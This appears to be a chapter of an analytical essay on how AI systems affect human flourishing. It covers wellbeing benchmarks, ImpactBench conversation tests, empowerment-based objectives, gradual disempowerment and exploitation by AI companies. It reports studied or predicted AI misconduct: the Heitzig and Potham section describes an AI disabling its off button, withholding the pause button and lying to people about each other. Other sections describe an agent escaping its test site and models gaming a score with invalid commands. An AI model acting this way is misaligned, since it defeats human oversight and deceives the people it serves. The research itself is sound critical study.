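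### Scoring answers

In July 2025, Hilliard and colleagues released the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which they built to test whether a model's answers support flourishing. Its seven dimensions are VanderWeele's six domains plus faith and spirituality. VanderWeele regards religious community as a route to flourishing rather than a part of it. Hilliard and colleagues added faith partly because research by the Barna Group, which studies religion and culture, found that people active in a church tend to flourish more.

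The original version has 1,229 questions. About 69% have a set answer and come from sources such as medical and ethics tests. The rest are open questions, such as "How can I tell if I am isolating myself too much?" A language model acting as an expert judges each open answer by a list of yes-or-no questions, for instance whether the advice is something the person could act on. The weighted results are then added up. Negative totals become 0, so harmful and useless answers both score 0, and the rest are rescaled so that the best possible total is 100.

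Judges for the other dimensions can score the same answer. If a question about retirement savings gets the advice to talk it over with family, the relationships judge scores that part too. Each dimension therefore has three scores: *O* for the questions with set answers, *S* for its own open questions and *T* for relevant answers to other dimensions' questions. The benchmark combines them with a geometric mean:

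*D* = (*O* × *S* × *T*)^(1/3)

The overall score is the geometric mean of the scores on all seven dimensions, (*D*₁ × *D*₂ × … × *D*₇)^(1/7). OpenAI's o3, the best of the 28 models in the first test, scored 74, 43 and 25 on the three parts of faith, for a faith score of 43. Its overall score was 72.

A very low score pulls down a geometric mean much more than an ordinary average, which reflects the idea that wealth can't make up for having no friends. For o3 the difference was small, since an ordinary average of its seven scores would have been 73. But if its faith score had been 5, the geometric mean would have fallen to about 53 and the ordinary average only to 68.

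The set-answer questions are a weaker part of the design. Knowing anatomy helps a model give medical advice, but it is weak evidence that the advice improves anyone's life. The character questions ask which of two short stories describes something clearly wrong by ordinary American standards in 2020. GPT-4o mini got 6% of these right, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, while its open advice about character scored 85. A gap that large suggests that the format confused the model and that this confusion largely explains its low overall score for character.

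After a panel of experts reviewed the test, the team later cut it to 807 questions, more than half of them open. In a December 2025 run, xAI's Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 scored highest, with 85, and the average for 20 models was 78. o3 rose from 72 on the earlier version to 84 on the new one, so much of the overall rise in scores probably came from the new questions and scoring.

### The same answers under Christian judges

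The December run also tested how much the scores depend on the account of flourishing the judges use. Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, kept the questions and the arithmetic but told the judges to apply a Christian account. Every model scored lower, and the average fell from 78 to 61.

| Dimension | General judges | Christian judges |
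|---|---|---|
| Faith | 79 | 48 |
| Happiness | 82 | 61 |
| Meaning | 74 | 55 |
| Finances | 83 | 67 |
| Relationships | 84 | 73 |
| Character | 66 | 56 |
| Health | 80 | 75 |

One question came from someone struggling to forgive a close friend. A typical model's answer was that forgiveness can help a person heal, with a suggestion to keep a journal or see a therapist. The general judges liked this answer, but the Christian judges marked it down for treating forgiveness as a way to feel better instead of a moral obligation. They preferred an answer that cited Scripture and suggested prayer and perhaps a pastor.

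Skytland and colleagues conclude that current models aren't neutral. They describe the models' usual outlook as "Procedural Secularism", which avoids theological claims, prioritizes individual autonomy and uses therapeutic language. They have a point, since recommending forgiveness because it heals the forgiver takes a position on what forgiveness is for.

But the person who asked about forgiveness hadn't mentioned religion, and the preferred answer might be no help to an atheist or a Muslim. Skytland and colleagues acknowledge that models can write Christian answers when someone asks for them, so the lower scores mostly show what models do by default. A Christian test would be fairer if the user had said she was a Christian, which user authorship would also require.

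### When traditions disagree about the good life

The Christian scores are one example of a much older disagreement about what makes a life good. Aristotle thought a good life consisted of meaningful activity in accordance with virtue. Confucian thinkers put more weight on harmony and obligations within the family and society, while Buddhists seek release from craving. An assistant that helps a young man leave the family business to follow his passion might improve his life by one of these standards and damage it by another.

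Defenders of flourishing can reply that the disagreement is limited. Few traditions are indifferent to illness or loneliness, and the Christian judges lowered the average health score by only 5 points. The Global Flourishing Study, which follows about 200,000 people in 22 countries, also draws on VanderWeele's domains. But people who agree that relationships matter can still disagree about whether the young man should stay.

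*Positive Alignment* proposes to leave such questions to many centres of authority. Developers would make broad base models, and communities would adapt them to their own values. It gives the example of a project in which about a thousand members of the public helped draft principles for a model. The resulting model showed less social bias and did equally well on standard benchmarks. Laukkonen and his co-authors admit that any choice of values has a cultural starting point, and that some people will find the result harmful.

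This approach would stop one company from imposing its view on everyone, but people within a community also disagree. A daughter who has quietly lost her faith might not want the assistant her church has adapted. *Positive Alignment* calls for both individuals and communities to keep the power to decide, but in this case their choices conflict. Her own choice should probably come first, though putting it first favours traditions that value individual choice.

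The American Enterprise Institute's new Council on AI Ethics doesn't expect a single answer. Its founding document, *Offloading Ourselves* (The New Atlantis, 2026), suggests asking who we hope to become before asking what to do about AI. An assistant could also ask the young man who he hopes to become, without needing a theory of the good life.

### Testing whole conversations

A single answer shows little about how an assistant behaves when a user pushes back. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) tested conversations of up to six turns. They turned 26 existing and newly submitted benchmarks, including the Flourishing AI Benchmark, into 809 criteria. Of these, 460 describe behaviour a model should show and 349 describe behaviour it should avoid.

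Each criterion had three scenarios, each with one version for a teenage user and one for an adult. A language model played the user and, at set points, pressed the assistant to fail. Another model judged whether the behaviour had occurred. With ten assistants, this came to 48,540 conversations.

The assistants showed the good behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant tests but avoided the bad behaviour in only 53.1%. The simulated users were trying to make them fail, so these figures don't measure how often assistants fail in ordinary use. The gap still matters, because it shows that assistants can be helpful and still behave badly. In physical health, for example, they showed the good behaviours 72.9% of the time but avoided the bad ones, such as diagnosing the user or recommending medication without a clinician, only 34.9% of the time.

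One conversation shows how hard such judgments can be. A simulated user asked GPT-5.6 Terra to help weigh a stable job against an offer in another city. Terra began with questions and a way to compare the options. The user grew frustrated and demanded a definite answer, so Terra wrote, "Turn down this offer." Archiwaranguprok and colleagues count this as a failure because the model made the choice for the user. But many people would want a friend to answer after the third request, and hearing an opinion may help someone who still makes the final decision.

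Human experts disagreed about such criteria too. On four criteria that several experts reviewed, pairs of experts gave the same verdict between 44% and 73% of the time, and they agreed least about whether a model had helped someone learn. The model judge matched the majority of experts in 83% of cases. It seems to be about as reasonable as a human judge, at least on these criteria, but its verdicts can still reflect values that the experts share.

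Another possible source of bias is that the judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, was also one of the ten models tested. Luna and the related model Terra took the top two places for both kinds of behaviour. Their answers may have been better, but the design can't rule out that Luna favoured answers like its own. A panel of judges from several companies would help, though not if similar training had given them all the same outlook.

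### When help makes people less able

Assistants did worst on learning, showing the good behaviours in 45.9% of learning tests and avoiding the bad ones in 16.3%. In one conversation, a simulated student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and outline. Claude first asked for the student's own ideas, but under pressure it wrote the entire essay. Although it then refused to invent citations, it had already done the student's thinking.

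This is a serious objection to any assistant that promotes flourishing by making life easier. Meaning, character and close relationships depend on abilities that people keep by using them. An assistant could raise a student's happiness every week of term, improving its short-term scores, and still leave her unable to form an argument by the end.

The evaluation standard in *Positive Alignment* counts help as successful only if the user also becomes more able to do the task alone. That suits a student, but it would be tiresome for someone who just wants her tax return done. People have always given up some skills to make time for others. The loss matters if the skill is part of the life a person wants, as well as a way to get something done. Most people could lose the ability to fill in a tax form without living worse lives, but their lives would be worse if they lost the ability to decide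 where to live or comfort a friend.

### Grading text and measuring lives

None of these benchmarks follows real people. Hilliard and colleagues say that finding out whether people flourish after taking a model's advice would require a long-term study, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues call their criteria proxies. Excellent advice can still fail to help because the user ignores it, or because she gets so much of it that she stops asking her friends.

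A defender can compare the benchmarks with laboratory tests of a new drug, which are quick and can stop a bad drug before anyone takes it, but don't prove that a drug works. That seems a fair defence of testing for harmful behaviour. It is a weaker defence of a high flourishing score, because nobody has yet shown that people who use high-scoring models live better.

Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, propose measuring the people instead. They would track physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing for individuals, companies and whole economies. They think surveys alone are too slow and costly, so they would add data such as health records, civic participation and air quality. They point out that such data must be interpreted carefully, since more visits to a counsellor could mean that people are unhappier or that help has become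 easier to get.

Their measure, Return on Flourishing, is modelled on return on investment. Flourishing, *F*, is a weighted sum of the six dimensions, and the return is

RoF = Δ*F* / *C*,

where Δ*F* is the change in flourishing and *C* is the cost. Suppose all six weights are equal, and a new AI system raises workers' financial score by 12 points but lowers their relational score by 6. *F* rises by 1, so the return is positive even though the workers have become lonelier.

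To prevent this, Ruan and colleagues would approve a system only if no important dimension fell below an agreed threshold and no affected group suffered an unacceptable loss. The system would also have to pass under other reasonable weights and do at least as well as the available alternatives. In their invented example, a company's AI raises output by 15% and cuts errors by 12%, but its workers lose autonomy, security and meaning. The company would have to redesign the work before expanding the system.

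Nobody has tried the method in the field. Training an AI directly on *F* would also be risky. The causal test would flag such an AI at once, because the AI would raise its score by changing people's happiness, relationships and sense of purpose. It might learn to lower their expectations because that was easier than improving their lives. Ruan and colleagues sketch an objective that combines profit or engagement with flourishing, but they say their measure isn't ready to serve as an AI's reward and should instead help people make decisions. A company could then use it to learn things that a benchmark can't show, provided that the company doesn't set its own thresholds.

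### How the flourishing standard judges the four cases

In case A, the medicine improves the patient's health but may damage other parts of her life. If it leaves her too drowsy to read, she could lose much of what gives her days meaning. The reminder meets this standard, but the robot knows only about her health, so it can't tell whether taking the drug is better for her overall. If missing the dose could kill her, this standard gives the robot a stronger reason than the preference view does to keep trying to get her to take it. Under the user-authored version of the standard, the robot should explain the danger and then accept her answer.

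The verdict in case B depends on how the user's narrower tastes affect the rest of her life. If she starts cooking for friends, the recommender may have done her good, even if its developers trained it only to get clicks. But it has been bad for her if she watches cooking videos alone until two in the morning, even if it had no incentive to change her tastes. The developers probably can't tell these outcomes apart using the recommender's data, because it includes what she watches but not whether she cooks for friends.

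The plea in case C fails because it takes time from the user's evening without adding to her enjoyment. She loses only a minute or so, but she may talk to the chatbot every night. The companion as a whole could still pass if it eases her loneliness, but Ruan and colleagues warn that someone can have fewer people to call when she is ill without feeling any lonelier. The problem extends beyond companion apps. The general-purpose models in ImpactBench avoided inviting further conversation in only 1.7% of the relevant tests, though some of their invitations may have been as harmless as "let me know how it goes".

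This standard adds the most in Case D. The user asked for the messages and likes them, but they could still weaken her relationships or her ability to speak for herself. An assistant that helps her apologise after a quarrel has served her if she finds the next apology easier to write, but not if after a year she can't answer her partner without it, even if she is pleased with each reply. The same help might be good for someone writing in her third language who would otherwise not write at all.

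## Preserving people's power to choose and act

To help people flourish, a developer needs some account of a good life, but people disagree about what a good life is. An AI system might avoid the disagreement by keeping people able to pursue whatever they turn out to want. For example, a robot that clears boxes from a hallway helps anyone who has to walk down it, whether she is going to the kitchen or moving out.

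This idea belongs to the capability approach, which the economist Amartya Sen began and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed. They judge how well people are doing by what they are able to do and be. In Sen's example, a person who is fasting may eat as little as one who is starving, but she could choose to eat. Under this approach, as under VanderWeele's account of flourishing, the widower's life can lack something even though he says he is content.

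Nussbaum listed which abilities she thought mattered, including bodily health, ties with other people and the ability to think critically about how to live. Sen preferred to leave the choice to public discussion. AI researchers who took up the idea have mostly tried to do without a list by measuring how many different futures a person can bring about.

### Measuring control in bits

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed such a measure in 2005 and called it empowerment. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, define it as

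*E* = max [*H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *A*)].

Here *A* is the series of actions a person takes, *S* is the situation she ends up in, and *H* is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The maximum is over all the ways she might choose her actions. Empowerment is how much knowing her actions reduces uncertainty about the future.

Suppose a woman stands in front of four doors, each leading to a different room. If she is equally likely to pick any of them, her destination has 2 bits of uncertainty (log₂ 4 = 2). Knowing which door she picks removes all of that uncertainty, so her empowerment is 2 bits. Now suppose she takes a faulty lift that stops at one of four floors at random, whatever button she presses. Her destination is just as uncertain, but knowing which button she pressed removes none of that uncertainty, so her empowerment is 0.

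In 2017, Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani suggested that empowerment could replace Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which require a robot to protect people, obey them and preserve itself. A robot following those laws has to know what counts as harm. Salge and Polani proposed that it should instead maintain three things: the person's empowerment, the person's influence over the robot, and the robot's own empowerment. The robot wouldn't need a definition of injury to avoid breaking someone's leg, because a person with a broken leg can reach fewer places.

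### Helping without guessing the goal

Du and colleagues added a weighted measure of a person's empowerment to an assistant's ordinary reward for things like avoiding collisions. They compared this with goal inference, in which an assistant guesses the person's goal from her movements and helps her reach it.

In the first test, a simulated person on a grid tried to reach a goal square, but heavy blocks hemmed her in and only the assistant could move them. Each method got 100 trials. When she started in the centre, goal inference always succeeded if the assistant was choosing between two possible goals and one was right. Its success rate fell to 55% if the true goal was missing from the pair, and to 50% if every square was a possible goal. The empowerment method always succeeded, though the person took an average of 4.8 steps instead of 2.6.

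Goal inference failed when the assistant moved a block onto the square the person was trying to reach. She then stood beside the block and waited, which gave the assistant no new evidence about her goal. An assistant that maximised her empowerment would have moved the block away, regardless of what was underneath.

Twenty people then played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft down to a landing site. A software copilot could override the player's controls but had no information about where the site was. The researchers rewarded one copilot for how widely the lander's final positions varied across ten random simulations, a rough substitute for true empowerment, which takes too long to compute during a game. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% with one trained without that reward. They also said the rewarded copilot made parts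 of the game easier and gave them somewhat more control over the lander, but the difference in control wasn't statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of questions they had asked.

When Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot kept the lander hovering and prevented the player from landing, because a hovering lander can still go to more places than a landed one. The same problem arises outside games, because people give up options whenever they commit to something. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a family that has fewer choices about where to go on holiday after having a child. An assistant that only kept options open might discourage them from having the child.

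Myers and colleagues also changed the measure. Klyubin's version counts the influence a person would have if she chose her actions to have as much influence as possible. Their version, effective empowerment, counts the influence of her actual behaviour, summed over time with less weight on later moments. They proved that, over a long enough horizon and under certain assumptions,

√*E* ≤ (*β*/*e*) × *J*,

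where *J* is how well people achieve their goals on average, *β* is how reliably they pick actions that serve those goals, and *e* is about 2.718. Raising effective empowerment therefore raises a lower limit on people's average success. But one assumption is that people's goals are spread evenly over every possible state of the world. Hardly anyone wants to be locked in a cupboard, yet the theorem gives that as much weight as being at home.

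In their experiments, Du's method did worse than random movement on grids with more blocks, while their own method kept working. They also tried it in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. In a cramped kitchen, a simulated cook scored 91 with their assistant, 69 with one that acted at random and 5 with Du's. In a ring-shaped kitchen, their assistant followed the cook's lead. It waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although a second pot was nearly full. They haven't tested the method with real people, who may be harder to follow.

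### Leaving the decisions to the person

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to a coding assistant that real people have used. Ordinary assistants often write a long block of code that contains one wrong assumption, which the programmer then has to find and fix. The researchers trained theirs to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer has a real choice.

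The researchers took existing programs and used a language model to estimate the probability of each next piece of text. The assistant then learned to write the longest continuation whose combined probability stayed above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.80 and the next four pieces have probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40. Multiplying them in turn gives 0.98, 0.93, 0.84 and 0.34, so the assistant writes three pieces and leaves the fourth to the programmer.

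Eighteen people worked on programming puzzles with this assistant and with an ordinary model limited to short suggestions, and 78% preferred this assistant. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the ordinary model. People accepted a larger share of its suggestions (8.1% against 6.2%) and deleted less of what they had accepted. The threshold was only about 0.06, a value people in a pilot test had tended to like, so its suggestions went well beyond the obvious. The study shows that programmers like an assistant that interrupts them less, but finding out whether they kept more control over their programs would require a longer study on real projects.

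Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) also applied the measure to AI agents in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*. They found that agents with more influence over a website usually did better at tasks on it. An agent's empowerment also rose sharply when it entered a valid administrator password, so the measure might help a monitor detect an AI gaining power that nobody meant to give it.

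But some agents scored well without achieving anything. In 40% of its runs on a copy of Reddit, one model left the test site and browsed the real internet. In a customer-service test, small models invented invalid commands, and the variety of error messages raised their scores. Counting possible futures also leaves out whether anyone would want them. Song and colleagues note that one strong job offer can be worth more than several poor ones.

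### Heitzig and Potham's measure of power

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) reintroduce goals. Following Sen, they count the goals a person could attain if she had them. Unlike the robot in an assistance game, their AI does not infer which goals she actually has. It needs a set of possible goals, a model of how the world changes, and a model of how people act when they have a given goal.

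The first quantity is her capability to attain a particular goal, *C*. A goal is a set of states of the world in which she would have what she wanted. If the world is already in one of them, *C* is 1. If events have ended without reaching one, *C* is 0. Otherwise,

*C*(now) = *γ* × E[*C*(next)],

where E is the expected value and *γ* is a number below 1 that gives less weight to goals that take longer. Apart from this discount, *C* is the probability that she would attain the goal if she had it, given her own mistakes and what the AI and other people do.

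Her individual power, *I*, combines these capabilities across all her possible goals:

*I* = log₂ Σ *C*^*ζ*, with *ζ* > 1.

The exponent *ζ*, which Heitzig and Potham suggest setting to 2, gives more weight to reliability. If we ignore discounting and goals already attained, a woman who could attain any one of four goals for certain has log₂(4 × 1²) = 2 bits of power. If each attempt would succeed only half the time, she has log₂(4 × 0.5²) = log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Without the exponent, she would have 1 bit in the second case. An AI that uses this measure therefore gains by making a few things dependable, such as a bus that runs on time.

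The next step combines the power of different people into a present total, *P*:

*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−*ξI*), with *ξ* > 0.

Suppose two people have 2 bits each and *ξ* is 1. The sum is ¼ + ¼ = ½, so *P* is 1. If one person has 4 bits and the other has 0, the sum is 1/16 + 1, and *P* is about −0.09. The equal split scores higher although both splits total 4 bits. This holds for every *ξ* above zero. If *x* = 2^(−2*ξ*), the sum is 2*x* for the equal split and 1 + *x*² for the unequal one, which is larger by (1 − *x*)².

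The size of *ξ* determines how strongly the total protects someone's last real choice. Heitzig and Potham proved that no gain to *k* others who have 1 bit each can make up for taking a person from 1 bit to 0, as long as *k* is no more than 2^*ξ* − 1. When *ξ* is 1, one other person's gain can't outweigh her loss, but with two others, the AI would favour the trade once each of them had more than 2 bits. To protect one person against eight billion, *ξ* would have to be about 33. An earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), recommended a value of at least 1. The 2026 version requires only that it be positive, so a developer could choose a value that protects the last choice very little.

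Long-term power, *L*, extends the total over time and uncertainty:

*L* = −log₂ E[(Σ *δ*^*u* × 2^(−*ηP*ᵤ))^*ρ*].

*P*ᵤ is the total after *u* steps, and *δ* is the AI's own discount on the future. The calculation is similar to the one for combining people's power. A larger *η* favours steady power over power that rises and collapses, and a larger *ρ* favours predictable outcomes. With *η* and *ρ* at 1 and almost no discount, a total of 2 bits in each of two years scores higher than 4 bits in the first year and none in the second.

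The AI then favours actions that lead to higher long-term power *L*, but doesn't always choose the one with the highest *L*. If an action is certain to lead to *L*, its probability is proportional to 2^(*βL*), so one more bit of power makes an action twice as likely when *β* is 1 and 32 times as likely when *β* is 5. Heitzig and Potham keep *β* finite because the measure probably misses something about human power, and an AI that maximised it might do great damage to whatever it missed. They also suggest using the measure as a limit on an AI that pursues something else.

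### What such an AI would probably do

Many behaviours that safety researchers want would follow from this objective without separate rules. For example, the AI would offer a good number of options but not too many, because people make more mistakes with long menus. If someone is about seven times as likely to pick the option she wants as any particular other one, the best menu has about six items.

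It would also ask for confirmation. Suppose a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and *γ* is 0.99. Her capability to get what she wants is 0.89 if the AI obeys at once and 0.96 if it asks her to confirm first. Asking a second time lowers that slightly. Up to a point, then, a person's mistakes give this AI a reason to ask again, whereas in Neth's hotel example Alice's mistakes gave Rob a reason to stop asking her. The difference is that this AI protects her ability to get whatever she wants and would not judge for itself whether the hotel is a good choice.

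Heitzig and Potham expect the AI to make binding promises about how it will respond to commands, since people can plan better when they can predict its behavior. They also expect it to follow social norms, share resources fairly and hesitate before doing anything irreversible.

The model also makes less welcome predictions. In most versions, the AI disables a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help. It usually lets people pause it, but not if they would do so too often, so the people most worried about the AI would be the most likely to lose the pause button. In one example, people have 100 bits of power while the AI is running and 90 while it is paused. The AI keeps the pause button working only if it expects a chance of less than about one in eleven that they will press it whenever they can.

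The AI might give people false beliefs about one another. If each person would cooperate only if they expected the others to, the AI could help them all reach their goals by lying to them about each other. The AI might also gain power faster than the people it serves, for instance by making discoveries that only it can understand.

Heitzig and Potham aren't sure these effects are bad, since they occur only when they increase human power as the AI measures it. That defence is weak if people doubt the measure. People who found out that an AI had lied to them about their neighbours would have a fair complaint, even if the lie had helped everyone cooperate. Heitzig and Potham do suggest penalising the AI for leaving people with false beliefs about each other, and having it plan as if it might break down, so that people depend on it less. All these predictions come from small mathematical models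 or informal argument, and Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to find flaws in the approach.

This measure of power also depends on how someone divides the possible goals. If leaving the country counts as one goal and each flavour of ice cream counts as another, a woman who loses her passport and gains two flavours has more power than before. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge the problem and suggest treating every possible state of the world as a goal. The developer then wouldn't choose the goals, but the amount of detail in the AI's model of the world would still affect the count. Nussbaum's list avoids this by naming the abilities that matter, but people then have to argue about what belongs on it.

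### When helping one person weakens another

An assistant that works for one user may have no reason to protect anyone else's options. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps booking the few meeting rooms. The manager's team never agreed to deal with the assistant, but its bookings make it harder for them to arrange their own work.

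They tested the effect on five-by-five grids with a simulated user, a simulated bystander and an assistant. The two people walked toward goal squares and got a new goal each time they reached one. Boxes and walls blocked some paths. One kind of assistant learned to increase the user's empowerment, and the other learned to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither assistant got any reward for helping the bystander.

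The researchers compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been beside an assistant that acted at random, and counted the bystander as disempowered if it was lower. The table gives the share of grids where this happened, out of 100 grids for each type of assistant.

| What the assistant can do | Increases the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
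| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The last row shows how much the objective can matter. Yang and colleagues think the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as interference with the user's goal. The second assistant assumed the bystander would move at random when it calculated the user's empowerment, so it already allowed for the interference. If Yang and colleagues are right, the bystander was safer with the second assistant because of a detail in the calculation that another design might not include.

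The assistants also did harm in ways other than freezing. One that couldn't pull boxes pushed some toward the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. Another built a narrow passage out of boxes and stayed in it. In some grids the bystander started out trapped in a corner by a box, and an assistant that could have moved the box left it there because the user never needed that square. Unlike Lindner and Bentzen's rule, the bystander measure counts such neglect, but only because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box by accident.

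The obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for empowering both people. Yang and colleagues tried this on 106 grids where an assistant rewarded only for the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and didn't change significantly in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. Someone who pays for an assistant might not choose one that does this, even if she would like her neighbours' assistants to do it.

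### Losing influence across a society

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes a similar loss on a much larger scale. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes and take part. If AI did most of the work, institutions would have less reason to respond to what people want. A company that replaces its staff saves money, and a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less need to keep its citizens productive. Each step could seem sensible, and no AI would have to seize power. Losses in one area could also make it harder to resist losses in another, since people with little economic influence have less say over the law.

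This argument is about how institutions work, so nobody can check it on a grid. People who still have votes could also use them to keep their influence. But the argument shows that measures of individual power can miss a loss of collective power. An assistant might give each person more options for the evening while voters together lost the ability to change a law. Heitzig and Potham mention that one could also measure a group's power to attain shared goals, but they don't develop the idea.

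### Many options and implanted values

A person can have many options and still lack autonomy. Suppose a woman could spend her evenings in four ways, and an AI system has gradually brought her to care about only one of them. She is free to choose the others but never will, and the value that guides her choice didn't come from her own reasoning.

Heitzig and Potham's measure gives her the same score before and after, because it covers the goals she might have, and she could still have any of the other three evenings if she wanted it. With four evenings available for certain, her power is 2 bits both times. One advantage is that an AI that maximises the measure gains nothing by changing what she wants, and so passes the causal test. But it would have no reason to stop another system from changing what she wants. And if a company used the measure only as a limit on a recommender that maximised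 clicks, the limit would not restrict how much the recommender could change her wishes.

Effective empowerment would reflect the change, because it depends on what she actually does. If she once chose among the four evenings at random and each led to a different outcome, her score was 2 bits. Now that she always picks the same one, we learn nothing new from knowing her action, so her score is 0. But a woman who has thought hard and decided to spend every evening on her novel would also score 0, so an assistant that maximised her effective empowerment would have a reason to make her waver.

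Defenders of the capability approach have a better reply. Nussbaum's list includes the ability to reflect critically on one's life, so someone who can no longer question her values has lost a capability, even if she still has all her options. Heitzig and Potham could add a goal such as "she has reconsidered and changed her mind" to their set of possible goals, if the AI's model of the world included people's beliefs. But that goal would be one among thousands, and would count no more than getting a particular flavour of ice cream. The objection therefore succeeds against simple counts of possible goals. Having options is part of autonomy, but a person also needs some say in how she comes to choose among them.

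### Options in the four cases

In case A, the care robot respects the patient's power to choose if it reminds her and accepts her refusal. Hiding the pill in her yogurt would take that choice away. But she would have far fewer options if she died or became bedridden, so an AI that put enough weight on her future power to choose might hide the pill to preserve it. It would then overrule her for her own sake without any theory of what is good for her. The drowsiness the drug causes would also count as a loss of options.

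The recommender in case B passes if the user can still easily find history videos, even though she no longer looks for them, and fails if it buries them so deeply that she couldn't find one if she tried. Effective empowerment would count against the recommender in both situations, but it would also register a loss for a user who had simply come to prefer cooking.

Case C fails, but only slightly. The plea makes saying goodbye a less reliable way to end the conversation. If "goodbye" worked at once only 60% of the time, leaving promptly would contribute 0.6² = 0.36 to her total instead of 1. That loss would barely change a total that covers thousands of possible goals, although most people would find this the clearest wrong of the four cases.

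The assistant in case D increases what its user can do today by letting her send a good apology that she couldn't have written herself. Whether it increases her power over several years depends on whether she can write one when the assistant isn't available. An AI that planned for its own breakdown would have a reason to teach her. If it used the method that Ellis and colleagues applied to code, it would write the greeting and stop before the part where she says what she is sorry for. The recipient is in the bystander's position, and an assistant that supplies manipulative tactics may give its user more control over the relationship by leaving the recipient with less.

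## Loyalty, exploitation and manipulation

A travel assistant can work against a user without removing any of her options. Suppose it lists forty hotels and answers her questions truthfully, but puts the hotel that pays the assistant's maker the largest commission at the top. She can scroll down, so she has lost almost no power to choose, but the assistant served the company where its interests conflicted with hers.

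On the loyalty view, a system serves a person if it takes her side when her interests conflict with someone else's. Nobody can tell whose side it is on while the interests agree. If the best hotel also pays the highest commission, a loyal assistant and a disloyal one will recommend the same room. An auditor therefore has to find or create cases where the interests differ, much as Højmark and colleagues did when they gave a model's grader and its users opposite preferences.

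### Exploited and better off

Most philosophers agree that exploiting someone means taking unfair advantage of them, but they disagree about what makes the advantage unfair. Wertheimer and Zwolinski discuss a hiker, lost in the desert, who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. She would have died without it, so she is much better off for having met the seller. Yet most people would say he exploited her.

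One explanation is that the seller gains too much. The simplest version, that a fair deal splits the benefit equally, gives an absurd result here. If the hiker values her life at $1 million, she gets 99.9% of the benefit and the seller gets 0.1%, so she would be exploiting him. Alan Wertheimer instead proposed that a fair price is the one in a competitive market where neither side could profit from the other's ignorance or desperation. If ten sellers had been standing on the same dune, the bottle might have cost a few dollars. The hiker is better off than if nobody had come, but worse off than if the seller had charged a fair price.

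Robert Goodin argued that exploitation is wrong because we ought to protect vulnerable people, whatever made them vulnerable, and an exploiter takes advantage of them instead. His account needs some limit, because a hungry customer is vulnerable to a sandwich shop owner, but the owner does nothing wrong by selling her lunch at the usual price.

Other philosophers see exploitation as a failure of respect. For Jonathan Wolff, an exploiter uses someone's circumstances without properly acknowledging that she is an end in herself, as Kant's formula requires. Wertheimer and Zwolinski reply that such accounts explain why unfairness is wrong but don't identify a separate kind of case. Benjamin Ferguson adds that the exploiter must believe, or be at fault for not believing, that his gain wrongs the other person. On this view, a company couldn't plead ignorance if its own data showed that price rises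 worked best on its loneliest users.

An AI user can be in the hiker's position. Suppose the widower pays $10 a month for his chatbot and feels less lonely. After a year the company raises the price to $60, and he pays because he would still rather do that than lose the chatbot. Other companies sell companions, but none of theirs remembers his stories about his wife, so competition doesn't hold the price down. Such attachments can be strong. When the companion app Replika removed its erotic role-play, users reported reactions that resembled grief, according to De Freitas and colleagues.

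The company could defend itself with what philosophers call the non-worseness claim. It had every right to offer no companion at all, the widower agreed to the price and gains from the deal, and nobody else loses, so the deal cannot be worse than no deal. Most writers on exploitation doubt this argument, though they find it hard to say exactly where it fails. The argument is weaker for the chatbot than for the water, because the seller found the hiker already thirsty, whereas the company helped to create the attachment it now charges for. If the widower also stopped seeing his friends because he had the chatbot, he may be no better off than if he had never downloaded it.

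### Giving AI companies a lawyer's duties

The law has long dealt with advisers who know more than their clients and could profit by betraying them. Lawyers and trustees are fiduciaries, which means they must act for the client's benefit, keep her confidences and avoid conflicts of interest. In 2016, the legal scholar Jack Balkin argued that online companies that hold intimate data should have similar duties, as "information fiduciaries". An AI assistant fits the role better than most websites, because people confide in it to get advice. A fiduciary travel assistant would refuse a hotel's commission, or at least tell the user about it. It also wouldn't use what a user had told it about her divorce to choose when to show her an advertisement.

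Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a company can't be loyal to both its users and its shareholders. The directors of most large American companies already owe a duty to shareholders. If the company depends on advertising, much of what would be good for users, such as shorter visits, would cost shareholders money. Khan and Pozen feared that a promise of loyalty would make such a company look trustworthy without changing how it earns its money.

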